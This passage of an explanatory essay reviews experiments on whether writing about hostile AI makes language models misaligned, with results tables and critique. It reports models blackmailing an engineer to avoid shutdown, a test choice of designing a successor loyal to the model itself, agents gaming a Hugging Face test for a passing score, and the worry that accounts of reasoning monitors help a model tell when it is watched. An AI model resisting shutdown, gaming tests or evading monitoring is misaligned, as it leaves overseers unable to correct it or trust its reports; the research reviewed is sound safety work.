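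Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one model, they used a filter that flagged about 9% of the text to remove most discussion of AI, along with passages about villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained another on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents in which AIs behaved badly, and a third on the same text plus documents in which AIs behaved well. The added documents made up about 1% of the total and included imitation research papers, news articles and science fiction.

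They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in 4,174 situations. Another AI had written these questions based on texts about AI safety. In one, based on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 works out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4, the model had to choose between designing its successor to follow the developers' goals and designing it to share the model's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the misaligned action.

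| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% does not mean that the ordinary model consistently favoured misaligned actions. The rise to 51% brings it to about chance, and there was no rise in situations the documents did not cover. The fall from 45% to 31% is more persuasive, and suggests that ordinary writing about AI pushes a model towards worse choices. But the filter removed news and safety research along with fiction, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from fiction.

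Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra documents about bad AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to identify and discourage in later training. However, some models given the bad documents only near the end of their initial training remained worse than the ordinary model.

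These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and measure how much the results vary by chance. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not predict what a model would do with access to a computer. They also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

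In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from many companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's model, Claude, did so. They concluded that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which left it unprepared for situations where it acted by itself. They thought it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned earlier, "most likely" from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a character.

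After a model was trained on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments do not establish this, because good stories might improve a model whatever had made it behave badly. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to train a large model without the hostile stories and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. The researchers' claim is also convenient for the company, because it shifts some of the blame from its training methods to other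 people's writing. Kutasov and colleagues are more careful, and say the main failure was in their own safety training.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the most efficient remedy was to train a model on conversations rather than fiction. After training on a small set in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas, the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. They also say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. That matters for the Hugging Face attack, where the agents were trying to get a passing score. Hostile computers in novels seldom have that goal, so reward in training is a likelier explanation for the agents' behaviour than science fiction.

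### Filtering, better stories and open discussion

If stories about hostile AI do make models worse, a developer could remove them from the training data or add better ones. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding worked much better than removing. Before the later safety training, models made misaligned choices 4% of the time when both methods were used, compared with 9% for adding alone. Adding documents lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The developer could add them near the end of the initial training instead of starting again.

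It is less clear whether the additions should be stories. Tice and colleagues tried more than 5,000 public-domain tales rewritten to include a kind AI, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. These helped far less than short, dense documents about how an AI should act in dangerous situations. The documents closely resembled the test questions, which may explain much of their advantage. Novels also contain a lot of scenery and plot. Anthropic had better results with fiction, perhaps because its models were more capable or because its stories explained the AI's reasons for acting well. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories mattered.

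Filtering out all the literature on AI risk would make a model less useful to safety researchers, and might leave it poorly prepared for situations in which it could gain by deceiving people. Tice and colleagues see a better case for removing particular texts, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when it is being watched.

The experiment gives little reason to think that it would be safer to stop writing about dangerous AI. The added documents about bad AI totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, and they raised one score by six points and the other not at all. A 5,000-word essay would be roughly a millionth of that total. A famous scenario counts for more, because thousands of people retell it, but developers choose their training data and can balance or leave out whatever does harm. Silence would also keep the warnings from voters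 and legislators, who have no other way to learn of a danger before it arrives. It might even weaken the remedy, because the documents that helped often show an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and Tice and colleagues took those situations from published writing about AI risk.
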